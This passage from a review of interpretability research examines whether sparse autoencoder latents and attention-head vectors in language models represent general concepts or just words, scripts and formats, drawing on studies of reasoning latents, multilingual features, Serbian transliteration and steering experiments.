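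The theorem makes the strong assumption that g averages to zero, which means that the reasoning texts in this model have nothing in common apart from the cue. If they also shared a second direction of strength 1, for reasoning itself, the SAE would keep 0.75 of that too. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours what is constant over what varies, but not that it favours words over concepts. The experiments were meant to determine whether reasoning has a constant direction of its own.

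The percentages also don't transfer directly to the dictionaries in the experiments. Ma and colleagues describe the Gemma 3 dictionaries as limiting the number of active latents rather than using an L1 penalty. They prove a similar bound for Top-K SAEs, under which the recovered share is at most K(2 ln 2n + 2)/n. With K = 32, the bound is about 16% for 4,096 dimensions, but for 144 dimensions it exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on the share.

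### One latent or many?

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single latents that researchers select by comparing activations. They don't rule out latents that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or a representation of reasoning that is nonlinear or spread over many latents. A direction for reasoning could also exist in the model without a latent of its own, as the direction for the letter S did on the word "short".

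The study also doesn't directly test the latents that Galichin and colleagues selected. For the Llama model, it used the SAE they trained but chose new candidates by a different method. Galichin and colleagues wrote before this study and do not seem to have published a reply. A weaker form of their hypothesis could still be true, since a latent for "wait" might well be active when a model reconsiders. The injection results count only against the stronger claim that such latents represent the reconsidering rather than the word. The claim in *How does Chain of Thought Think?* concerns the causal effects of features, which inserting words into ordinary text doesn't measure.

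### Counting surface and semantic latents

Reasoning might be an unusually difficult concept for a dictionary to capture, so it is useful to know how many of all the latents in a dictionary have a semantic explanation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate this in *Beyond Token Scale*. They agree with the criticism of SAEs trained on single tokens, but attribute the problem to the training method and propose training on longer stretches of text.

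Their method divides text into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. A Mean-Chunk SAE averages a chunk's activation vectors and learns to reconstruct that average. A Cross-Chunk SAE instead uses the average to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk. Suppose that in a 32-token chunk, the cue "wait" has a strength of 10 on one token and 0 on the rest, while the direction for changing a plan has a strength of 1 on every token. After averaging, the cue has a strength of only 10/32, or about 0.31, while the change of plan still has a strength of 1. Averaging therefore favours properties that persist over a passage, provided that the model represents them on most of the passage's tokens.

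Wang and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, each with 65,536 latents and one billion tokens of text. They drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and showed a language model ten strongly activating contexts per latent, all from different documents. The judge did not know which SAE a latent came from. It had to choose one of three levels:

| Level | Requirement |
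|---|---|
| 0 | No reusable rule covers at least six of the ten contexts |
| 1 | A single surface rule is enough to account for eight or more |
| 2 | A shared meaning or function accounts best for six or more |

Exact words, fixed phrases, punctuation, markup and named entities counted as surface rules. A latent counted as semantic only if it was at level 2 and no surface rule was enough to explain it. In the ordinary Batch Top-K dictionary, 172 of the 1,000 latents passed, compared with 348 for Mean-Chunk. This difference is well beyond the sampling error of about two to three percentage points. The other 828 latents in the ordinary dictionary include some for which the judge found no rule at all, so they aren't all surface latents.

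A latent can pass this test without being general. The rubric doesn't require it to fire on every instance of the concept, and the judge sees only strong activations, so a latent for bridges could pass as easily as one for transit. A latent for a single famous bridge might fail because named entities count as surface rules, even if it responded to descriptions of the bridge that don't name it. A latent can also pass with four exceptions among the ten contexts. The census is therefore better evidence of how common word-like latents are than of how many general concepts a dictionary contains.

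Wang and colleagues also tested five kinds of reasoning more directly, including planning, induction and backtracking (revising an earlier choice). For each kind, they selected one latent per dictionary and set the activation above which it counted as detecting the reasoning. A language model then rewrote 100 new passages in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed its typical words. The other kept the words but removed the reasoning, for example by using "wait" in a request to wait by an entrance.

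With the typical words removed, the Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of the passages with backtracking, while the latents from the two token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. The comparison favours the chunk-level dictionaries, because the rewrites specifically removed or kept the words that had activated the token-level latents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it by arguing that someone searching for examples of reasoning would want to find those without such words. But a fairer test would also have used the words that most activated the Mean-Chunk latents.

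The combined score for all five kinds of reasoning is the average of the share of reworded passages on which a latent fires and the share of cue-only passages on which it does not. A latent that never fired would score 50%, with 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The ordinary dictionary scored 46.6%. A third chunk-level design, which combines the other two, scored between 59.2% and 64.0% at three of its settings, modestly above that 50% baseline.

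Even so, the backtracking result suggests that the model's activations contain information about a change of plan beyond the word "wait". If so, part of the problem that Ma and colleagues found may come from the token-level dictionaries rather than the model. The two studies used different models, though, and backtracking is a much narrower concept than reasoning.

### Consequences for the accounts of generality

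Neither study discusses the philosophical accounts of generality, so any consequences for those accounts are inferences. The results count most clearly against abstraction-as-subtraction as a description of the latents that Ma and colleagues tested. A latent that represented what all reasoning shares should not fire on text about wiping a table, or almost stop firing when someone rewords a simple sum. Class nominalism doesn't justify the label "reasoning" either, because the latents' extensions include some texts without reasoning and omit some texts with it.

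A prototype of a writing style, such as planning aloud in the first person, would fit the results better than a prototype of reasoning. With a prototype of reasoning, an unusual piece of reasoning could activate the latent more weakly than a typical one. But paraphrasing the passages that activated each latent most reduced its activation to less than 5% of the maximum. It is hard to see why adding seven and two would become such an atypical case of reasoning merely because the text no longer said "I need to".

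Abstraction-as-representation is harder to rule out, because on that account a phrase can stand for reasoning if later layers use it that way. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that single words can trigger reasoning in base models, and that editing the training data turned "Chicken" into such a word. A latent for "First, I need to" could be part of a similar process, but it could not be the model's only sign for reasoning, since it barely activated on the reworded marble problem. Ma and colleagues' tests of activation could not show whether later layers use the latent as a sign at all.

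## Does a feature survive a change of script, language or wording?

Ma and colleagues found rewordings that stopped the reasoning latents they tested from activating. Other features keep responding through much larger changes, such as translation into another language or even a switch from text to pictures. These features are the best evidence that networks represent something more general than particular words.

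### Photographs, drawings and written names

The idea of looking for such features came from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in the human brain that each respond to one person in many forms. One fired for photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and for her written name, but not for other names. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, it also fired for pictures of her as Catwoman.

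*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar units in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text. The best-known example, the "Spider-Man" neuron, responds to the comic-book character in costume or in a drawing, to a picture of a spider, and to a picture of the word "spider". These images look nothing alike, so the neuron is not tied to one visual form. But a spider and Spider-Man are different things that share a name and an emblem, so a neuron that responds to anything associated with the word "spider" would behave the same way.

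Another neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". OpenAI, which developed CLIP, reported that forcing this neuron to fire could make the network classify a dog as a piggy bank. The neuron therefore affects CLIP's classifications, but the label "piggy bank" is right for only some of the things it responds to. Hume's thinker makes a similar mistake about triangles, but corrects it after recalling other kinds of triangle.

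CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the model stored the information along a direction or in some more complex structure. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find such directions.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test whether the latent depended on English, they gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example, this latent had the highest average activation in the dictionary. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

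Holding the latent at ten times its maximum activation, in a context where it would normally be inactive, made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent therefore affects the output in a way that fits its label, as well as responding to the right inputs.

There is weaker evidence that the latent fires whenever a text refers to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept, and they treated the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check. Those sentences are an easy test because an encyclopedia's opening sentence names and describes the bridge. A story that mentions an orange bridge in the fog without naming it would be a harder test.

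Even if this latent responded identically across scripts, languages and wordings, it would still represent one particular bridge. It also activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and other sights in San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that activation may reflect how central an example is, or that the dictionary may be imperfect. The word "Bridge" in the bridge's name also activated a latent for the word "bridge" in several languages, and another for that word in the names of particular bridges, such as the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke". The dictionary thus has both broader and narrower latents that activate on the same token.

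The transit latent's weak activations include odder examples, such as mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. These examples make "ways past an obstacle" seem less far-fetched as an alternative name for the latent, although Templeton and colleagues don't consider very weak activations especially meaningful.

A latent for errors in code is better evidence that a feature can cover a class with varied instances. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typing errors in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, two kinds of error that share no spelling. When the researchers set the latent to a large negative value, the model predicted the output a faulty program would have produced without the bug. This was the only latent they had found that clearly worked across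 many programming languages. Latents for Python syntax carried over to Java to some extent, but not to Haskell. The researchers also suspected that other latents represent other kinds of error, so this one may not cover the whole class.

### Circuits that languages share

A latent that fires in several languages might still play a different role in each. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore traces how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it is asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to imitate the computation of the model's neurons instead of reconstructing activation vectors.

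In each language, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in the simplified diagram for every language.

The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. Replacing smallness with heat made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language, and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. This is stronger evidence than activation alone, because features from English worked in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength, and they began to change the answer only at about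 four times. The example is also a selected success. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

They also measured how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation, using paragraphs on many topics. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, and those in the middle layers were much less so. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, particularly between Chinese and the two European languages. In its summary of the work, Anthropic takes the shared features to indicate "a degree of conceptual universality".

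English still has a special position. The multilingual features for "large" have stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which depend more on additional features for each language. A follower of Berkeley might suspect that the model works with English words that stand for the concept. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) provides some evidence against this. Models trained on different proportions of English developed shared representations even when no language was dominant in the training data.

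*RomanLens* (2025) reports that when models write in a non-Latin script, Latin-letter spellings of the words appear in the last six or seven layers. The researchers describe these spellings as a bridge between concepts and the output script. Because they appear so late, they are probably a step towards writing the word rather than the model's sign for the concept.

### One language in two alphabets

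Translation changes the script, the grammar and often the exact meaning at once. In Serbian, the script can change alone, because people write the language in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and can convert between them letter by letter. For example, the word for "ferry" is "trajekt" or "трајект", which a reader recognizes as the same word but a language model receives as different tokens.

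Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Serbian's two alphabets to test SAEs for five Gemma 3 models. The dataset had 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in Serbian in both alphabets. For every sentence, Karne recorded which of 65,536 latents were active at the last token in three or four layers of each model.

The measure was Jaccard overlap, the number of latents active on both sentences divided by the number active on at least one. If two sentences activate the same number of latents, an overlap of 0.6 means that three quarters of the latents active on each sentence are also active on the other. Bolik and colleagues also used this measure to compare words.

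Averaged over all the models, the overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in two alphabets, 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one alphabet, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Karne concluded that changing the script alters the representation less than paraphrasing does. The separate results show that this depends on the size of the model:

| Serbian sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
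| Same sentence, two alphabets | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, both Latin | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, both Cyrillic | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrase, two alphabets | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, both Latin | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, two alphabets | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, a sentence had barely more in common with its own transliteration (0.50) than with an unrelated sentence in the same alphabet (0.49), so script mattered about as much as content. In the largest model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21. In the three larger models, and only in those, changing the script had less effect than paraphrasing.

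Reading the latents at the last token could inflate the overlap. If the sentences end in a full stop, that token is the same in both alphabets, and latents for the end of a sentence would fire on both. Those latents would also fire on unrelated sentences, so the gap in overlap between related and unrelated sentences is more informative than the overlap itself. That gap grew from 0.08 in the smallest model to 0.44 in the largest.

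Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They rewrote text from languages with non-Latin scripts in Latin letters and looked for the neurons and latents associated with each language in both versions. The two sets overlapped little, and the set for the rewritten text barely overlapped with the set for English.

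These results don't contradict Karne's, because Verma and colleagues examined only units they had selected for responding to a particular language. A latent for ferries could work in both scripts while a latent that seems to represent Russian responds only to Cyrillic letters. Naming Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent after the Arabic language would have been a similar mistake. Verma and colleagues also used fairly small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. In addition, many languages rarely appear in Latin letters in the text models are trained on, whereas Serbian writers regularly use both alphabets.

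### Why wording matters more than script

In a larger study, Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, repeated the comparison with 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected them where necessary. The study covered every layer of Gemma-3-27B, with dictionaries of 16,384 latents. The last column below converts each average overlap into a rough number of shared latents, assuming that each sentence activates 20:

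| What changes | Comparison | Overlap | Shared, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 17 |
| Wording | English and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 15 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic | 0.50 | 13 |
| Script, language and wording | English and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 11 |
| All of these and the meaning | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 | 5 |

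The overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, consistent with what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. The overall pattern also held in smaller Gemma models and in Llama-3.1-8B, although the overlap between scripts was only 0.48 in Llama.

Both sides can cite the finding that changing the wording affects latents more than changing the script. Transliteration replaces the tokens of every word, while a paraphrase may keep some of them. If latents only detected tokens, transliteration should affect them more than paraphrasing does. It affects them less, so many latents must respond to something beyond tokens.

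Transliteration keeps the meaning, but it also keeps every word in its place. A latent for the word "trajekt" (ferry) in either spelling would survive it without representing ferries described in other words. A paraphrase mostly keeps the meaning but changes the words, and latents survive it less well. On this reading, many latents have generalized from spellings to words, but not all the way to concepts. Karne offers another explanation, that larger models have finer-grained features that register small differences in meaning between paraphrases.

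A test of these explanations could use sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "the ferry left before the storm" and "the storm left before the ferry". If the first sentence shared more latents with the second than with a paraphrase like "the boat sailed ahead of the bad weather", the explanation based on words would be more plausible.

### From sets of latents to single latents

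An average overlap doesn't show that any single latent is invariant. Suppose each English sentence and its translation activate ten latents apiece and share five, for an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. The same five latents might carry over every time, while the rest respond to only one language. Or a different five might carry over each time, so that every latent misses half of the translations and none is invariant.

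The latents that do carry over need not represent what the text is about, either. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined latents that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model's final answer. Several fired on full stops and colons where the reasoning ended and the answer began. The answers were always numbers, so this part of the text looked much the same in every language. Another fired on "is", "ist" or "es" when the word introduced the answer, so it is general across spellings but represents a grammatical role.

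Karne's second study also followed individual latents. It started from every case in which a latent fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, in four layers of Gemma-3-27B. Karne looked up each latent's label on Neuronpedia and had a language model discard about a third of the labels, mostly because they described surface form. A latent with a label such as "airport" should then fire on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the latent did not:

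| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

The same latents did not fire on unrelated sentences 77 to 96% of the time, so they were responding to a great deal of the content in Serbian. However, Karne had selected them for firing in two languages, which excluded latents that respond only to English. Even among the selected latents, up to a third of the cases failed in Serbian Cyrillic.

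The selection also makes the English and Russian results look better, because each latent had already fired on another sentence with the same meaning in that language. Karne therefore treats the gap between languages as an upper limit. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem. It showed no clear difference in layer 16, but in layer 53 the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48).

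For example, one latent labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. An "airport" latent missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about Timbuktu's airport. Some latents failed on Latin script instead, such as a "diseases and conditions" latent that missed only the Latin version of a sentence about infectious diseases.

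Karne suggests that latents work best on the forms a model has seen most often. English accounts for about 40 to 45% of the pages in a large public web archive, Russian for 6 to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Perhaps 70% of Serbian text is in the Latin alphabet. The miss rates rise as the text becomes rarer. This is only a correlation across four kinds of text, but differences in meaning can't explain the gap between the two Serbian alphabets.

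### When the name is wrong

A miss can also occur because the label describes the latent badly. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label fitted the latent's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of them, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept at least partly in only 58%. In the rest, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that wasn't about that concept. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

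Such a latent may represent something more general than its label, or it may have several unrelated meanings. Either way, its inactivity on the Serbian version doesn't show that it can't detect the labelled concept in Serbian. Karne was the only judge and knew the layer and alphabet of each case, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the check shows that the study measured two problems together, because some latents respond to a concept in fewer forms than the label suggests and some respond to content that the label leaves out.

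Latents with labels about meaning were not more invariant either. Karne also reported miss rates without the label filter, which can be used to calculate the rates for the discarded latents. In layer 16, the discarded latents missed Serbian Latin about 13% of the time, compared with 21% for latents with labels about content. In layer 53, the figures were about 23% and 26%. The uncertainty is too large to say that the discarded latents did better, but they didn't do clearly worse. A latent for full stops, for example, is about surface form but survives almost any translation.

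The model may also recognise a concept that a particular latent misses. Karne notes that a more general latent might fire in its place on the less familiar text. Absorption could have a similar effect if, for example, a latent for Serbian Cyrillic news had taken over part of the "athletes" direction. Researchers could check this with a probe, as Chanin and colleagues did for the letter S. Neither of Karne's studies used a probe this way or removed a shared latent to see whether the model understood the Serbian text less well.

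## Does the model use a feature to stand for a whole class?

On Berkeley's account, a particular sign becomes general through how it is used, which for a latent means what later layers do with it. Observing that a latent fires on a translation doesn't show this. To find out, researchers have to change the model's activations or examine the weights that later layers apply to them.

### Ways to test for use

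Suppose an activation vector is (3, 1), and a latent with the direction (1, 0) is active at strength 2, so it contributes (2, 0). Ablation removes this contribution and leaves (1, 1). Activation patching replaces all or part of the vector with the corresponding values from another prompt, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto. Steering adds more of the direction, so adding four units to the original vector gives (7, 1). In each case, researchers then run the rest of the model and see how its output changes.

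We can use the weights to predict how a latent affects the model's output without running the model on any text. A language model last multiplies its final vector by a list of numbers for each token to get that token's score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the latent's direction is (1, 0) and the lists are (2, 0) for "bridge" and (0, 2) for "ferry". Each unit of the latent then adds 2 to the logit of "bridge" and nothing to that of "ferry", so ablating the latent when its activation is 2 should lower the logit of "bridge" by 4.

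This prediction covers only the direct path from the latent to the output. If a later layer used the latent to infer that the ferry won't run in a storm, the prediction would not include that effect, even though this kind of use would make the latent general.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tests whether the representations that affect a model's answers also stay the same across formats. It studies relations, such as being the opposite of something. The model has to work out the relation from a few examples in the prompt, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", and apply it to a new word, an ability called in-context learning.

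The researchers tested seven relations, including antonyms, categories, causes and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination and used four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

They worked with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced, combines the heads that most affect the answer. To find these heads, the researchers mismatch the examples in a prompt, pairing "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so that the model can no longer infer the relation. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and calculate

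effect = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it)

If the probability of "dirty" as the opposite of "clean" rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the head has an effect of 0.25. The researchers average each head's effect over all prompts and select the heads with the largest effects, five of them in Llama 3.1 70B. The function vector is the sum of these heads' outputs at the last token.

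A concept vector is also a sum of head outputs, but the researchers choose the heads by representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they calculate the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They then calculate the rank correlation between these similarities and a list that has a 1 for each pair with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. For example, take two invented heads and four prompts:

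| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym (open), antonym (multiple-choice) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Category (open), category (multiple-choice) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Antonym (open), category (open) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Antonym (multiple-choice), category (multiple-choice) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Antonym (open), category (multiple-choice) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Category (open), antonym (multiple-choice) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

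Head A groups prompts by format and has a correlation of 0, while head B groups them by relation and has a correlation of 0.83, the highest possible here. Only head B would contribute to the concept vector, whether or not it affects the model's answers.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors for one relation were nearly at right angles between open and multiple-choice questions. Within a format type, their similarity averaged 0.90, even across relations. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although format still had some influence. The two methods' top 20 heads had none in common, and their top 100 had six.

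Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector represents something like "antonym in a multiple-choice question", while a concept vector represents "antonym". The concept vector is more general but seems to matter less for the model's answers. When the researchers moved attention head outputs from one format to another, the most effective heads again included several that produce the function vectors and none that produce the concept vectors.

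As with perpendicular probe directions, though, the angle between two function vectors can understate how much they have in common. In the same experiment, outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to open English questions by up to 0.23, while the largest effect of outputs from open English prompts on multiple-choice questions was 0.02. Later layers can evidently use some of these different vectors in a similar way, but not equally well when the prompt types are swapped.

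Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that duplicate each other, because the others may make up for the change. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads could be backups of this kind, or that they could detect the relation while the function heads carry it out.

### Steering towards an antonym

To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers mixed examples of two relations in one prompt, such as English antonyms and translations from English into French. Without intervention, the models tended to translate. The researchers then added a vector for the other relation at the last token. When the query was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French word "salé" or "sale" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained most from each vector for antonyms, in percentage points:

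| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the French function vector produced an antonym in the wrong language. The multiple-choice function vector mostly produced the opening bracket of an answer such as "(d)". Across all relations, function vectors generally had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

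A further test mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors taken from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). A vector that only promoted English words could not have this effect. The same vector produced "sweet" in one context and "muerto" in another, as expected if it represented the antonym relation and the context supplied the language.

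But concept vectors worked only if the prompt already contained examples of the relation. In an earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) tried both kinds of vector on prompts with no examples. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors produced the right answer 58% of the time and concept vectors 2%. They also found that concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no steering effect, so the stability of concept vectors across formats may depend on how researchers construct and apply them.

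### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 study also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next". In one version of the task, the model had to name the next item in a familiar list, such as Tuesday after Monday. In the other two, it had to find the nearest letter or word after an asterisk in a jumbled row. All three use the idea of what comes next, but no attention head represented it consistently. The highest correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations such as antonyms.

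Llama 3.1 70B still got 98% of the list questions right and 62% of the others. It could therefore apply "next" to weekdays, months and numbers even though the method found no representation of "next" shared across the tasks. Opiełka and colleagues link this to failures on letter-string analogies, which ask, for example, what "ghi" becomes if "abc" becomes "abd". The answer is "ghj" in the normal alphabet, but a prompt can define a shuffled alphabet in which another letter follows "i".

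The model answered 35% of these questions correctly with the normal alphabet, 10% at the mildest level of shuffling and none at the two strongest levels. With an alphabet of symbols it scored 15%, where guessing would score 10%. One would expect this pattern from a model that had memorised the order of the alphabet. A general concept of "next" should work with any order the prompt supplies.

The link is only suggestive. The researchers used 20 prompts per alphabet, each with a single example, and the model scored only 35% even on the alphabet it knows best, so something other than "next" may have been the main difficulty. The tasks also differ in more than surface form, because one requires recall and the others require searching the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that the model could represent "next" in a nonlinear way that their method would not detect.

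Even where concept vectors exist, they don't determine the model's answer. For antonyms and categories, they often represented the right relation on prompts the model got wrong.

### Latents that promote a word

A latent can influence the output without representing anything more general than a word. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights directly to calculate which tokens each latent promotes. They called a latent semantic if its ten most promoted tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. About 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met these criteria. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from nearly zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer in each model.

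The latents that passed vary widely in how general they seem. One in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", which could reasonably express the concept of cold. Another promotes "your" and its counterparts in Thai and Korean. A third promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which have little in common except their letters.

Liu and Deng then ablated 100 of these latents in each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each latent, they used the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of the token it promotes most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control latents that did not meet the criteria. So the weights predict a real effect, but they do so for a latent for the string "ex" as well as for a latent for cold.

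Many other latents have effects that a list of promoted tokens would not reveal. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a query vector at the current position with key vectors at the earlier ones. Liu and Deng identified latents whose directions should strongly change these vectors in the next layer. Ablating these latents changed the head's attention more than ablating matched controls did, by a median factor of at least 43 for queries and 9 for keys. A latent like this could help the model find the ferry in a text without making the word "ferry" more likely.

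Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied the least general latents they could find, those that respond to one word and its variants. They ablated such latents in every layer of five models, with seven combinations of model and type of dictionary. In 178 of 208 layers, this lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating control latents did. The average change was larger in late layers:

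| Model | Dictionary | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Batch Top-K | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Batch Top-K | −0.070 | −0.229 |

If all other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.262 reduces the odds of the word by about 23%, and a drop of 0.020 reduces them by 2%. The effect also varied by kind of word, averaging −0.52 for numbers and −0.06 for ordinary nouns, and only 13% of the latents for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1. "Necessary" is therefore a strong word for Cho and colleagues' findings. They measured how likely the model was to write the word next and did not test whether it could still understand the word or answer questions about it.

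The latents also differed in how replaceable they were. The researchers ranked all tokens by their scores, read from the activation vector just after the ablation. In the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma 2, the word's rank was no more than about twice its original value for 62 to 71% of the latents. In the LlamaScope dictionaries, this was true for 96 to 98%, so other latents probably carried the same information. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the dictionaries' training. However, the LlamaScope dictionaries were for Llama models, so the difference could also come from the models.

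### Latents without a fixed effect

If a latent stands for a class, its effect on the output may vary with the instance. Suppose a latent helps a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. It should raise the logit of "apple" when the word is "apple" and the logit of "car" when the word is "car". If the logits of "apple" and "car" change by (1, 0) in the first case and (0, 1) in the second, the two changes have a cosine similarity of 0, although the latent helps copy a word both times.

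Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for two kinds of latent in three dictionaries for the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They call a latent pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, and value-like if it concerns fixed information, such as which country a city is in. To find pointer-like latents, they selected those active on at least 90% of the examples in a task, across many different prompts and answers. The four tasks included copying a word, applying invented rules and translating.

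In one task, the prompt assigned labels to pairs of arbitrary words, and the model had to find a pair in a list and give its label. Ablating nine selected latents of a Top-K dictionary reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine control latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Ablating the selected latents reduced accuracy more than ablating the controls in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary, though in one of them accuracy fell only to 95.7%.

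Some of these latents work on more than one task. In the Top-K dictionary, the five latents for copying and the nine for labels had four in common, an overlap of 0.40. None of the latents selected for the four tasks was also selected for cities and countries.

The researchers also ablated each latent separately in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in all the logits. Of 239 pointer-like cases, only three had effects that consistently pointed in one direction, and another three had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The rest had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns they tested for.

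Value-like latents had more regular effects. Among cases with enough data, their effects showed some low-dimensional structure in 14% for ReLU dictionaries, 36% for Top-K and 30% for Matryoshka. But a single consistent direction was again very rare, occurring in 25 of 10,632 cases. Removing a latent for France might raise the probability of another country in one sentence and of another language in the next.

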